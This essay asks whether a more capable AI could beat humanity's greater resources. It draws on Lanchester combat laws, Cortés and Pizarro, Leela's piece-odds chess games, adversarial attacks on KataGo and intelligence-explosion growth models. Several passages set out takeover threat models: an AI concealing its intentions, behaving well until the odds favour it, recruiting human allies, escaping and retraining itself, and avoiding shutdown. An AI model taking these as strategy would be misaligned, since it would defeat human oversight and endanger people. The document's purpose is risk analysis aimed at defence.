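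Jones checked whether performance at the board game Hex ever jumped suddenly, because a jump might have meant that a program had hit on a key insight. Performance rose smoothly with computing power, but he cautions that Hex's simple rules might explain this.

### Numbers against quality

The contest formula combines the size of a force with the quality of its members. In 1916, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester separated the two in a pair of models of how armies wear each other down.

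Under Lanchester's *linear law*, a side's strength is the quality of its fighters multiplied by their number. This suits hand-to-hand combat along a line, where each fighter faces one opponent at a time and the rest wait. It also suits artillery that fires blindly into an area, because a smaller force there is harder to hit. Under his *square law*, strength is quality multiplied by the square of the number. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies this law to direct fire, where fighters shoot at targets they can see.

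Suppose 900 ordinary soldiers face 300 soldiers who each shoot nine times as effectively. If everyone can aim at everyone else, each of the 300 has three opponents shooting at him, while the 900 have one opponent for every three of them. This ninefold difference cancels out the smaller side's ninefold advantage in shooting, and the two armies destroy each other. If the soldiers have to fight in single file instead, the 300 kill nine opponents for each loss and win with 200 survivors.

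| Opponents' advantage in numbers | Quality needed to match it, linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Under the square law, doubling the number of combat drones quadruples a force's strength, while making each drone twice as good only doubles it. The law applies only to the machines that fight, so if a million copies of an AI plan a battle fought by a thousand drones, the number to square is still a thousand.

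The square law sets the rate at which numbers trade against quality, which is different from a contest exponent of 2, because a contest exponent determines how often the stronger side wins. In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins, so Hirshleifer treats them as the limit of the contest formula as *s* goes to infinity.

*On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) adds chance to the model. For the weaker side to win, the two forces must at some point be about equal, and from then on each side has about an even chance of winning. If a battle has a 20% chance of reaching that point, the weaker side wins about 10% of the time. The paper also includes a version in which combat follows the square law when forces are small and moves toward the linear law as they grow. Real armies might behave like this because only so many people can shoot at one target without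 getting in each other's way.

Tactics can also change the result. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, considers a green army fighting a red army twice its size, with each green unit three times as effective as a red one. Under the square law the reds win, because their strength is 4 and the greens' is 3. If the greens can split the reds into two halves and fight them one at a time, the greens win with nearly 60% of their force intact. An AI that was good at planning might gain more from arranging such fights than from building better weapons.

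### How well Lanchester's laws fit

Battles do not follow the laws closely. MacKay reports that when researchers fitted more flexible versions of the laws to battles such as Kursk and the Ardennes, the best-fitting values varied enormously. He therefore thinks such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle. He also cites one analysis of many battles, which implies that strength grows as numbers to the power 0.7. This would make numbers matter less than quality, the reverse of the square law.

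According to *Using the Fractal Attrition Equation to Construct a Metamodel*, attackers in historical land battles suffered more casualties the more heavily they outnumbered the defenders. Casualties rose in proportion to the force ratio to the power 0.685, so doubling the ratio corresponds to about 60% more casualties. Under Lanchester's laws, however, outnumbering the enemy should keep casualties down. One possible reason for the rise is that commanders bring more troops when they expect a hard fight.

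Lanchester expected the square law to hold in the air. Horwood, MacKay and Price tested this with data from several wars in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* and found that the law doesn't hold there. In the Battle of Britain, the Royal Air Force's strength grew as its numbers to the power 0.8, and the Luftwaffe's as its numbers to the power 1.3. In the Pacific war, the exponents were 1.3 for the Americans and 0.9 for the Japanese. All four are much closer to 1 than to the square law's 2, and in both campaigns the defenders had the lower exponent and gained nothing from massing their aircraft.

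The Battle of Britain data combine all the fighting in a day, which makes the two laws harder to tell apart. The Vietnam data cover individual air encounters, in which American losses didn't depend significantly on how many aircraft either side had.

### The Me 262 and the Mustang

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) used the square law to argue that AI will favour quantity over quality in war. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the armed forces, also examined hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They suggested that the American military should use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and local commanders' freedom to decide how to reach their goals.

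Their historical case is the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first operational jet fighter. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* gives their figures. In 1945 the jet was about nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51 Mustang. The square law implies that three times as many Mustangs could overcome that advantage. In a modern version, 300 aircraft with the same ninefold advantage lose to 950 cheaper drones.

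The arithmetic is correct. Under the square law, the superb aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. But under the linear law, the strengths are 2,700 and 950, and the superb aircraft shoot down every drone while losing about 106 of their own. Horwood and colleagues' results suggest that air combat is closer to the linear law, so the Americans may have needed about nine times as many Mustangs rather than three times as many.

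The real jets lost. Air & Space Forces Magazine records that on 10 April 1945, American bombers and their Mustang escorts shot down 30 of 50 Me 262s and lost 10 bombers to them. This was one day's fighting, and most of it doesn't measure how a jet fared against a Mustang. Germany was also outnumbered. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Coming of the German Jets* puts the odds against its conventional fighters at six or eight to one by April 1944. Nor could better aircraft make up for shortages of fuel and pilots. In Horwood and colleagues' account, the Luftwaffe was fighting on several fronts and couldn't fuel or crew the aircraft that German factories were still delivering.

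Heitzenrater and colleagues argue for quantity partly on the basis of cost, and that argument doesn't depend on the square law. A crewed Chinese J-20 would cost about 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to an existing experimental drone, so the same money would buy about 4.7 times as many drones. To offset those numbers, the J-20 would need to be about 22 times as good as the drone under the square law, or 4.7 times as good under the linear law. Even a 4.7-fold advantage would be hard to achieve against a capable drone.

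Their view that a ninefold advantage is probably about the most any side can get against a sophisticated opponent seems less secure, because it is based on wars between human engineers who read the same journals and copied each other's designs. The dispute is about whether an AI could get further ahead than that. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese fighters and lost about 50 men. The Sudanese were not a sophisticated opponent by the standards of the time, and humans might be in the same position against a superintelligence.

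### Small forces that beat large ones

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec Empire, which had millions of subjects, fell within two and a half years. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro used a force of 168 men to capture the Inca emperor Atahualpa while an Inca army of tens of thousands camped nearby. People who worry about an AI takeover often cite these conquests because in each one a small group with some advantages in technology and experience defeated opponents who held nearly all the land, people and wealth.

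Comparing only the Spaniards with the populations they conquered greatly overstates the Spaniards' advantage in quality. Under the square law, 500 soldiers who defeated 50,000 would have to be 10,000 times as effective, but Cortés didn't win with Spaniards alone. In 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. He returned the next year with tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs. By then smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population, including an emperor.

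Pizarro arrived just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother, and he too found allies among peoples the Incas had conquered. Even so, the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

These conquests are therefore weak evidence that quality can overcome enormous numbers in battle, but much better evidence that a small force can gain control of many people it didn't start with. Cortés even recruited most of the larger Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him, after capturing its commander, Pánfilo de Narváez.

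We also remember the expeditions that succeeded more than those that failed. Narváez later led a failed expedition to Florida, and of the about 300 men who marched inland with him in 1528, four eventually reached Mexico. Nobody has a complete list of small forces that set out to conquer large societies, so we can't calculate a success rate from Cortés and Pizarro.

Outnumbered defenders have a better record. In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina had roughly ten times as many aircraft as Britain had Sea Harriers. Horwood and colleagues cite a British squadron commander, Nigel Ward, who preferred to send his aircraft out in pairs because two pilots could easily keep track of each other, while a formation of ten or fifteen had trouble telling friend from foe. The British only had to disrupt the attacks, and Argentine pilots often dropped their bombs early and went home after detecting a patrol.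 An AI that wanted only to avoid shutdown would have a similar defensive task. Taking over the world would be much harder, because the AI would have to defeat its opponents and then control them.

### How much better planning can achieve

The historian John Keegan argued in *Intelligence in War* (2003) that knowing the enemy's plans seldom decides a battle. In one of his cases, Crete in 1941, the British knew from decoded German messages that parachute troops would attack, but they still lost the island. Keegan was writing about having information rather than thinking well, and a better commander might have held Crete with the same messages.

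Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that capable armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Against an opponent who chooses at random, the cleverest possible player still wins only a third of the rounds, so the exponent for ability is zero, meaning that more ability gives no advantage. But this holds only if the opponent's choices are truly random, and people are bad at choosing randomly.

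Weisiger's best historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if they had noticed sooner, they could have cut off the advancing army. He writes that an artificial general intelligence might have found the best plan, but that the plan would still have been a gamble. He also points to Ukraine, where both sides have answered drones with jamming and nets, and to Afghanistan and Iraq, where overwhelming force didn't give the United States the governments it wanted. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla similarly judges that strategic air power failed again in the war on Iran, even with help from AI.

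These are good reasons to doubt that a country with the first such system could easily defeat its rivals. They apply less well if the AI itself is the enemy. Weisiger assumes that nuclear weapons would deter an attack, but if an AI had copies in many countries, there might be no target to threaten. He also correctly notes that an AI would have no reliable way to reach computers that are cut off from the internet. However, the Stuxnet worm did reach such computers at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010, probably on a memory stick that somebody carried in.

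### What changes in a conflict with an AI

A value of *s* describes one contest between sides that have already committed their resources. A conflict with an AI would probably involve many small contests, so the rule for combining them would matter as much as the exponent. At *s* = 0.5, an AI with a tenfold advantage wins a single contest 76% of the time. Its chance of success is 99.5% if it needs to win most of 21 independent contests, which is higher than its chance of winning one contest at *s* = 2, but only about 0.3% if it needs to win all 21.

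Many takeover plans would include some steps that could tolerate failure and others that could not. An AI stealing money could fail sometimes, as long as nobody traced the failures, but if it had to conceal its intentions from every inspection, one failure would ruin the plan. Its opponents can take advantage of this by making sure that a single discovery has serious consequences.

Secrecy also changes how much each side commits. The contest formula counts only the resources each side commits to the fight. If humanity has a thousand times the AI's resources but commits only a thousandth of them because it doesn't know that a conflict has begun, the contest is even. Hidden fighters also gain in Lanchester's models, because they can aim at opponents who have to fire blindly. In one version, ten hidden fighters destroy a force of a hundred and lose five of their own, provided that each is a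 thousand times as likely to hit a given opponent as that opponent is to hit them. Under the ordinary square law, ten fighters with the same advantage in accuracy would lose only about half a fighter on average, so hiding helps mainly by creating that advantage.

MacKay describes another case that favours a small, superior force. When targets are plentiful, its members find them immediately, while its opponents get in each other's way and cannot benefit from their greater numbers. The early part of the battle then follows the linear law, even though both sides aim their fire. The small force may still lose later, when targets become scarce. An AI attacking millions of badly protected computers might do very well at first for the same reason.

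A new weapon can improve the quality of one side's forces more than anyone had planned for. Its value usually falls as opponents find countermeasures, as they have with drones in Ukraine. An AI's speed matters because people might need months to design a defence and build it in quantity, while the AI could design the next weapon in days. But the AI would also have to build that weapon, and manufacturing would be slower than design.

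Recruiting allies could matter more than any weapon. If an AI has 1% of the world's resources and its opponents have 99%, its chance of winning at *s* = 2 is about one in 10,000. If it persuades people who control another 30% to join it, the split becomes 31% to 69% and its chance rises to about 17%. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade people to act against their core interests. But the Tlaxcalans didn't think they were acting against theirs when they joined Cortés, and an AI could likewise offer to help a government or company that wanted to beat a rival.

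A side that can choose when to fight will avoid contests it expects to lose. Very unequal opponents often settle without a battle because the weaker side gives up, as it does in Hirshleifer's difference model. The battles on record are therefore disproportionately those in which both sides thought they had a chance, and they may understate how much a very large advantage is worth. An AI that expected to become stronger could behave well until the odds favored it. Its opponents would do best to test and restrict it early, while it still ran on computers they could switch off.

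## Chess and Go with unequal material

In chess, a stronger player can give *piece odds* by starting without one or more pieces. Removing pieces until both players win equally often shows how much material a lead in skill can make up for. War allows no such test, because the same war can't be fought twice with generals of different ability. By the traditional count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points.

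### An amateur against Stockfish

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, played with unequal material against Stockfish 14, a chess engine rated about 3,549. He put his own rating at about 1,100. With equal material, the Elo formula gives him one win in 1.3 million games.

| Stockfish started without | Points, titotal against Stockfish | Games | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
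| A rook | 39 to 34 | about 50 | about 2% |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | 4 | 50% |
| The queen | 39 to 30 | 10 | 90% |

He won by avoiding serious mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever he could. At queen odds he began with 1.3 times as much material as Stockfish. Once both sides had lost their knights and bishops, he had 27 points against 18, or 1.5 times as much, and Stockfish had few pieces left to set traps with.

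Removing one of Stockfish's rooks helped him much less than removing both its bishops, although two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook. Rooks start in the corners and usually come into play late. Stockfish could therefore play the opening with nearly equal forces, and it often made up most of its material deficit before his extra rook had done anything.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared people fighting a superintelligence to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles argued that the details of such a game hardly matter, because the amateur will lose. titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can win, and that at every level of intelligence some imbalance of resources is too large to overcome. He also suggested that a weaker AI under human control might defeat a much smarter hostile one.

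He is surely right that a large enough imbalance decides the game, since even a perfect player can't checkmate anyone with a lone king. But his numbers are a poor guide to how large the imbalance has to be, because Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent would always find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so its search doesn't favor moves that would confuse a weak player. In lost endgames it sometimes moves its king away from the action to postpone checkmate, which makes the win easier for someone who didn't know how to force it. A human master in the same position would set traps, and titotal himself suspected that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish for this reason.

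### Engines trained for the handicap

Before 2023, even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2,000 when giving piece odds, according to *Search-contempt* (2025). Most of the progress since then has come from Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine. In March 2024, Leela used its ordinary network in fast games at knight odds against the grandmaster David Navara and lost 7–3. Its developers then trained networks specifically for handicap games, and Leela beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, 9.5–4.5. In January 2025, Leela narrowly lost a slower match to Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, which also gives the scores of the two earlier matches.

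Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs Leela's handicap bots on his home computers, has helped arrange harder tests. On 29 November 2025, players at a chess club in Jerusalem faced Leela in 31 slow games at rook odds. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Against players with an average rating of 2,166, that result gave Leela a performance rating of 2,321, roughly the strength of a FIDE master, two titles below grandmaster. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* also reports that the organisers offered prize money, and that Leela moved at blitz speed while playing up to 12 games at once on one graphics card.

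In the queen-for-knight challenge of March 2026, Leela played without its queen and its opponent played without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela scored more than 86% in the first 300 games, so he allowed an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and international masters (the title just below grandmaster) then played more than 400 games before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize. His total score was 20–14, despite a losing record on his first day. Nobody else reached an even score at that speed.

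| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time for each human | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Benjamin, rated 2,473 | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 (44%) |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, world number 2 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14–2 (88%) |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 (71%) |
| Rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2,714 | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 (75%) |
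| Queen for knight | Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 (41%) |

The result against top-50 grandmasters was 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses, a performance rating of 2,909. Nakamura scored two points out of 16 (12.5%), while other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games at knight odds, without a win. The Spectator nevertheless treated Nakamura's result as a demolition.

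titotal won nine games out of ten at queen odds, but by the end of 2025 a human needed to be close to international master strength just to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz. Part of the difference is time, since blitz is hard on the human. Much of the rest must come from training, because Stockfish is at least as strong as Leela in ordinary chess. The experiment had measured how badly one engine handles a position its developers never prepared it for.

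### How Leela overcomes the handicap

Leela's developers trained its handicap networks against programs that imitate human players, so they learned which positions people tend to get wrong. Leela avoids exchanges, keeps many threats on the board, and accepts an objectively worse move if a human is likely to answer it badly. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* quotes Nakamura during his match: "I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all." In Jerusalem, Leela's wins came from deep complications that a master can usually work out with enough time. Nobody beat it there with a move accuracy below 97%, as measured with Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% to 92%.

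More calculation did not help by itself. According to a comment under the forum post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, earlier versions got worse when they examined more than about a thousand positions per move, because the search rejected Leela's best tricks after finding refutations that few humans would have found. The method in *Search-contempt* limits how thoroughly the engine works out its opponent's replies, so it still allows for mistakes. With 800 positions per move at queen odds, this raised the win rate from 35% to 58%. Against humans online, it added about 150 rating points. A better model of the opponent helped more than a deeper search for perfect play.

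### What time, simplification and practice are worth

The two rook-odds results in the table allow a rough estimate of how much extra thinking time helps the human side. In a 60-move game, the Jerusalem players had two hours each and the grandmasters had five minutes. Leela's performance rating was 588 points lower against the Jerusalem players, who had 24 times as long, or about 4.6 doublings. Each doubling of human thinking time therefore lowered Leela's rating by nearly 130 points. This corresponds to a contest exponent of about 1.1, which means that a human with twice the time had slightly more than twice the odds of winning. The two groups were very different, but Kaufman separately estimated in the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that tripling the time adds roughly 200 points, which gives almost the same exponent. He also guessed there that Nakamura could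 make the match close with about three times as long.

The human starts with a winning position and loses it only by making mistakes, so extra time helps the human more than it helps Leela. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* therefore suggests that anyone who can beat Leela at knight odds in slow games must have a "fair time control", a speed at which the two are evenly matched.

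Simplifying the position helps because, as titotal found, each exchange leaves Leela with fewer ways to create problems. But simplifying is hard against an opponent that avoids exchanges. In the queen-for-knight games, beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and strong players often failed to win endgames in which they were still a piece ahead. Advice about which positions to aim for quickly became outdated. Benjamin won his first two games in blocked positions with symmetrical pawns, long a weakness of engines. A year later, Leela was often choosing blocked positions itself because its opponents couldn't break through without giving back material.

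Practice may be the most underrated of these advantages. David Paravyan, a strong grandmaster, played well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before winning one. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a search for an old, sharp opening that Leela would enter, which led to a win after a few failed tries. Practice works because Leela does not learn between games and a player who loses can always play again. Xiong credited his own win partly to many earlier games against the queen-odds bot.

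The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that, in slow games, a player rated about 2,400 would break even against its engine if the engine started without a rook, and a player rated about 2,600 would break even if it started without a knight. VnExpress puts Leela's rating in ordinary chess above 3,600, so a rook makes up for a gap of about 1,200 points and a knight for about 1,000. With equal material, a 1,200-point gap would mean odds of a thousand to one against the weaker player. These numbers are rough because engine ratings come mostly from games between engines, but they still show that a one-piece advantage can give an even chance to a player who would almost certainly lose with equal material.

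How much an extra piece helps, though, depends on how well the player can use it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, perhaps 600 when that player is rated 1,800, and about 50 between average eight-year-olds. Children leave pieces where the opponent can take them, so an extra one doesn't last.

### Who chooses to play

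Online records contain far more games than any match, but people choose whether to play and when to stop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts games by the human's rating, the time limit and the handicap, which ranges from two knights to a queen and both rooks. Its author thinks the results overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning consistently move on while people who keep losing try again.

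This effect can be surprisingly large. Suppose half the players with a certain rating would beat Leela 80% of the time, the other half would beat it 20% of the time, and each player stops after their first win. The better players need 1.25 games on average and the others need five. Together they win 2 games out of every 6.25, or 32%, although their average chance of winning is 50%.

Players also tend to copy Leela's fast pace even when they have plenty of time, and some resign early because the games are unrated and they can always get a rematch. The author guesses that such effects inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. The inflation is probably worse for some of the smaller handicaps, because too few highly rated people had played. One user with more than a thousand games produced a visible spike in the results.

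The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems because the players had a fixed number of rounds and a reason to try hard. But it had only 31 games, so luck alone could account for a performance rating anywhere between about 2,220 and 2,460. Most of the players were 12 to 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings, so Leela may have been stronger than the result suggests.

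### Handicaps and blind spots in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and the weaker player can start with a handicap of extra stones on the board. This gives a finer scale than chess pieces do. As in chess, a modest material handicap can offset a large gap in win rates. Without one, humans would lose nearly every game to KataGo, the strongest freely available program. Yet its main developer has guessed that the very best professionals need only about two stones to have an equal chance in a slow game, and another strong player put the figure at three or four.

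KataGo has had a little training for unequal games. In some of its games against itself, one side searches up to eight times as many positions as the other, and both sides receive this information. The stronger side learns to complicate the game, and the weaker side learns to simplify it. Even so, the developer believes top human players are better than KataGo at giving very large handicaps to weak opponents, because they know what weak players find difficult.

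KataGo also has a weakness that no handicap match had uncovered. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could consult while choosing its moves. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting but lost to human amateurs.

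The adversarial program wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the method by studying game records. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving it nine stones, a handicap with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

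More search protected KataGo only slightly. When the researchers raised its search from 4,096 positions per move to 10 million, the attacker's win rate fell from 97% to 72%, though the 72% comes from only 50 games. KataGo's odds improved about 14-fold for roughly 2,400 times the computing, which implies a contest exponent of about a third. Searching 10 million positions can take over an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

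KataGo's developer responded by adding example positions to its training, and the original attack soon stopped working. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the updated program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences more thoroughly: later versions of KataGo trained on more of these positions, a program put through nine rounds of attack and defence, and another program built on a different type of neural network.

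| Defence | Positions searched per move | Win rate of a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Example positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Example positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences partly worked. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of games to attackers it had already faced, and the attacker that won 81% of games at the lower search setting won only 4% at 4,096 positions. But every defended program lost many games to some new attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which a human who knew the original could parry just as easily. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since it gives a program little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge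 in the same way. Chess engines have similar lapses. The Spectator describes a game in which Stockfish evaluated a position as an almost certain win, although a human could readily see that its pieces could not break through.

These results are encouraging for the less skilled side, because a player that is superhuman on average can still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. They also show that strength is not always a single quantity. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the attacker, so no set of Elo ratings could describe all three.

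People would have a better chance of using such a weakness against a hostile AI if they looked for it before the AI escaped. Wang and colleagues needed a copy of KataGo that stayed the same while their program practised against it. An AI company has this kind of access to its own models and could test one a million times before release. Once an AI had escaped and could retrain itself, its opponents would lose that advantage. An AI could also use the method against the automated systems that guard a bank or a power station, without being better than them at anything else.

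### What carries over to a real conflict

Odds games don't show how large a material advantage people would need to offset an AI's greater skill in a real conflict, because nobody knows what would correspond to a rook. How the estimates have changed is more useful. In March 2024 a grandmaster could comfortably beat Leela at knight odds in fast games, but 14 months later the world number 2 lost to it 14–2. When people defeat an AI that has fewer resources, the result only shows what that AI could do with the training it had at the time.

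Chess and Go allow only the moves in their rules, which limits what skill can achieve, since even perfect play cannot save some positions. In a real conflict, either side could do things the other had not considered, which should favour the side that is better at finding them. But the larger side would also have options that a board game does not allow. People could cut the power to a data centre, and titotal remarks that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your servers.

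Everything on a board is also visible. Nakamura knew from the first move that he had an opponent, what its goal was and how many pieces it had, so his games don't measure whatever an AI would gain from secrecy. But hidden information would also make it harder for the AI to plan. Leela can look many moves ahead because it can calculate exactly what the board will look like after each move, and nobody can do that for a stock market or a government.

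In chess, the fixed supply of material helps the side that starts with more. A player with an extra queen keeps that advantage until the opponent captures it, and can wear the opponent down by trading pieces, because captured pieces never return. An AI could earn money, recruit people or restore deleted copies from a backup, so its opponents might be unable to wear it down. But people can also build and recruit, so which side gains from a delay depends on which grows faster. Chess players also control all their pieces, whereas governments and companies may refuse to cooperate or even change sides.

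Taking turns greatly helps the slower player. Leela waits while its opponent thinks, but a real adversary would not. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as people would, in effect, halve their thinking time 6.6 times. If each halving were worth 130 rating points, as in the rook-odds games, the total would be about 860 points, or most of the value of a knight. Nobody has measured the effect over such a range, and it would be smaller if the AI had to wait for factories.

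The human players could lose a hundred games and keep playing. A civilisation that lost control to an AI might not get a second chance, so it would have to get the kind of practice that helped Xiong and Paravyan beforehand, against weaker systems. The AI would also lack direct experience. Leela's model of human error comes from an enormous number of chess games, while an AI planning a takeover would have no record of earlier takeovers to learn from, though it might have read a great deal about how people behave in wars and frauds.

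The handicaps were also small. Without its queen, Leela still has 77% of its opponent's material. An AI discovered early might control less than a thousandth as many resources as its opponents, and no chess handicap comes near that ratio. However, any resources that people had not yet committed would be like titotal's rook in the corner.

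## Growth models and research records on self-improvement

Leela became much better at handicap games within 14 months because its developers retrained it. An AI that could do this kind of work might improve itself, and each improvement might help it find the next. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that it could design a better machine, since designing machines is one of those activities, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

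Good's argument needs an assumption about returns to reinvestment, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes Chalmers's version: an increase of a given size in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If a system 10% more intelligent than its makers can always design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the hundredth generation is nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the makers. If each gain is only half as large as the one before, the series never gets more than about 21% above them. (Both figures assume a scale on which such percentages mean something.)

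### Whether the gains would feed on themselves

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. While *k* was below 1, the neutron level rose a little after each adjustment, then levelled off. When *k* reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes, and it took that long only because a few of the neutrons were released late. If *k* had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of an intelligence explosion would likewise depend on delays. An AI that rewrote its own software could reinvest its gains much sooner than one that had to wait for a new chip factory.

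People who expect *k* to be below 1 for AI can argue that returns to thinking are logarithmic. Suppose an AI's gain from working on itself is the natural logarithm of the work it puts in. With 1,000 units of work, it gains 6.908 units. If it then adds those units to its work, the gain rises only to 6.915. Yudkowsky imagines that in this case millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy would. Others expect *k* to be slightly above 1, because the world economy is full of clever people reinvesting their discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially. AI would then speed up growth gradually as it took over more of the work.

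Yudkowsky argues for a *k* well above 1. He reasons that people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers but could never use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent changes to itself. He adds that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the later gains were not exponentially harder to find, though he calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". How hard it was for natural selection to improve brains may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for engineers to improve software.

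Chalmers's own evidence is Alan Turing. Chalmers argues that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He also thinks that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. If so, greater intelligence doesn't reliably bring the greater design ability that an intelligence explosion needs.

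Thorstad also objects more broadly that the explosion requires very fast growth to continue for a very long time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of world population, which fitted the accelerating growth of the time and projected an infinite population by 2026. He expects AI's growth to slow down too, because of shortages of energy and capital, the laws of physics, and whichever part of the process is hardest to speed up.

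He also doubts that more computing brings proportionally more intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This is a fair objection to predicting exponential growth in "intelligence" without defining it. But it has little bearing on self-improvement, which depends on how much better the machines became at research.

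*Rebooting the singularity* responds to critics such as Thorstad partly by defending a weaker hypothesis, which it calls nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to support. That seems sensible, since an AI could become dangerous long before it was as far above us as we are above mice.

### A growth model with a threshold

Economists have a standard model of research that makes the dispute more exact. Let *A* be the level of an AI's software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing, and let *L* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

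A′/A = c × L^m × A^(−b)

where A′ is the rate at which *A* is rising, so A′/A is its proportional growth rate, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *m* measures how much extra effort helps. With *m* = 0.6, twice as many researchers make growth about 52% faster rather than 100%, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. With *b* = 0.5, each doubling of *A* lowers the growth rate by about 29% if effort stays the same.

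With a fixed human staff, therefore, each doubling would take 1.41 times as long as the last. But if AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(m−b). It rises if *m* is greater than *b*, that is, if r = m/b is greater than 1.

The table uses *b* = 0.5 and supposes that the first doubling takes one year.

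| | *m* = 0.6, r = 1.2 | *m* = 0.5, r = 1 | *m* = 0.4, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | the same | 1.07 times |
| Time to improve a thousandfold | 7.5 years | 10 years | 13.9 years |
| Time to improve a millionfold | 11.2 years | 20 years | 41.8 years |
| Time to improve a trillionfold | 14 years | 40 years | 209 years |

In the first column, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. That is physically impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point. In the last column, growth keeps slowing indefinitely.

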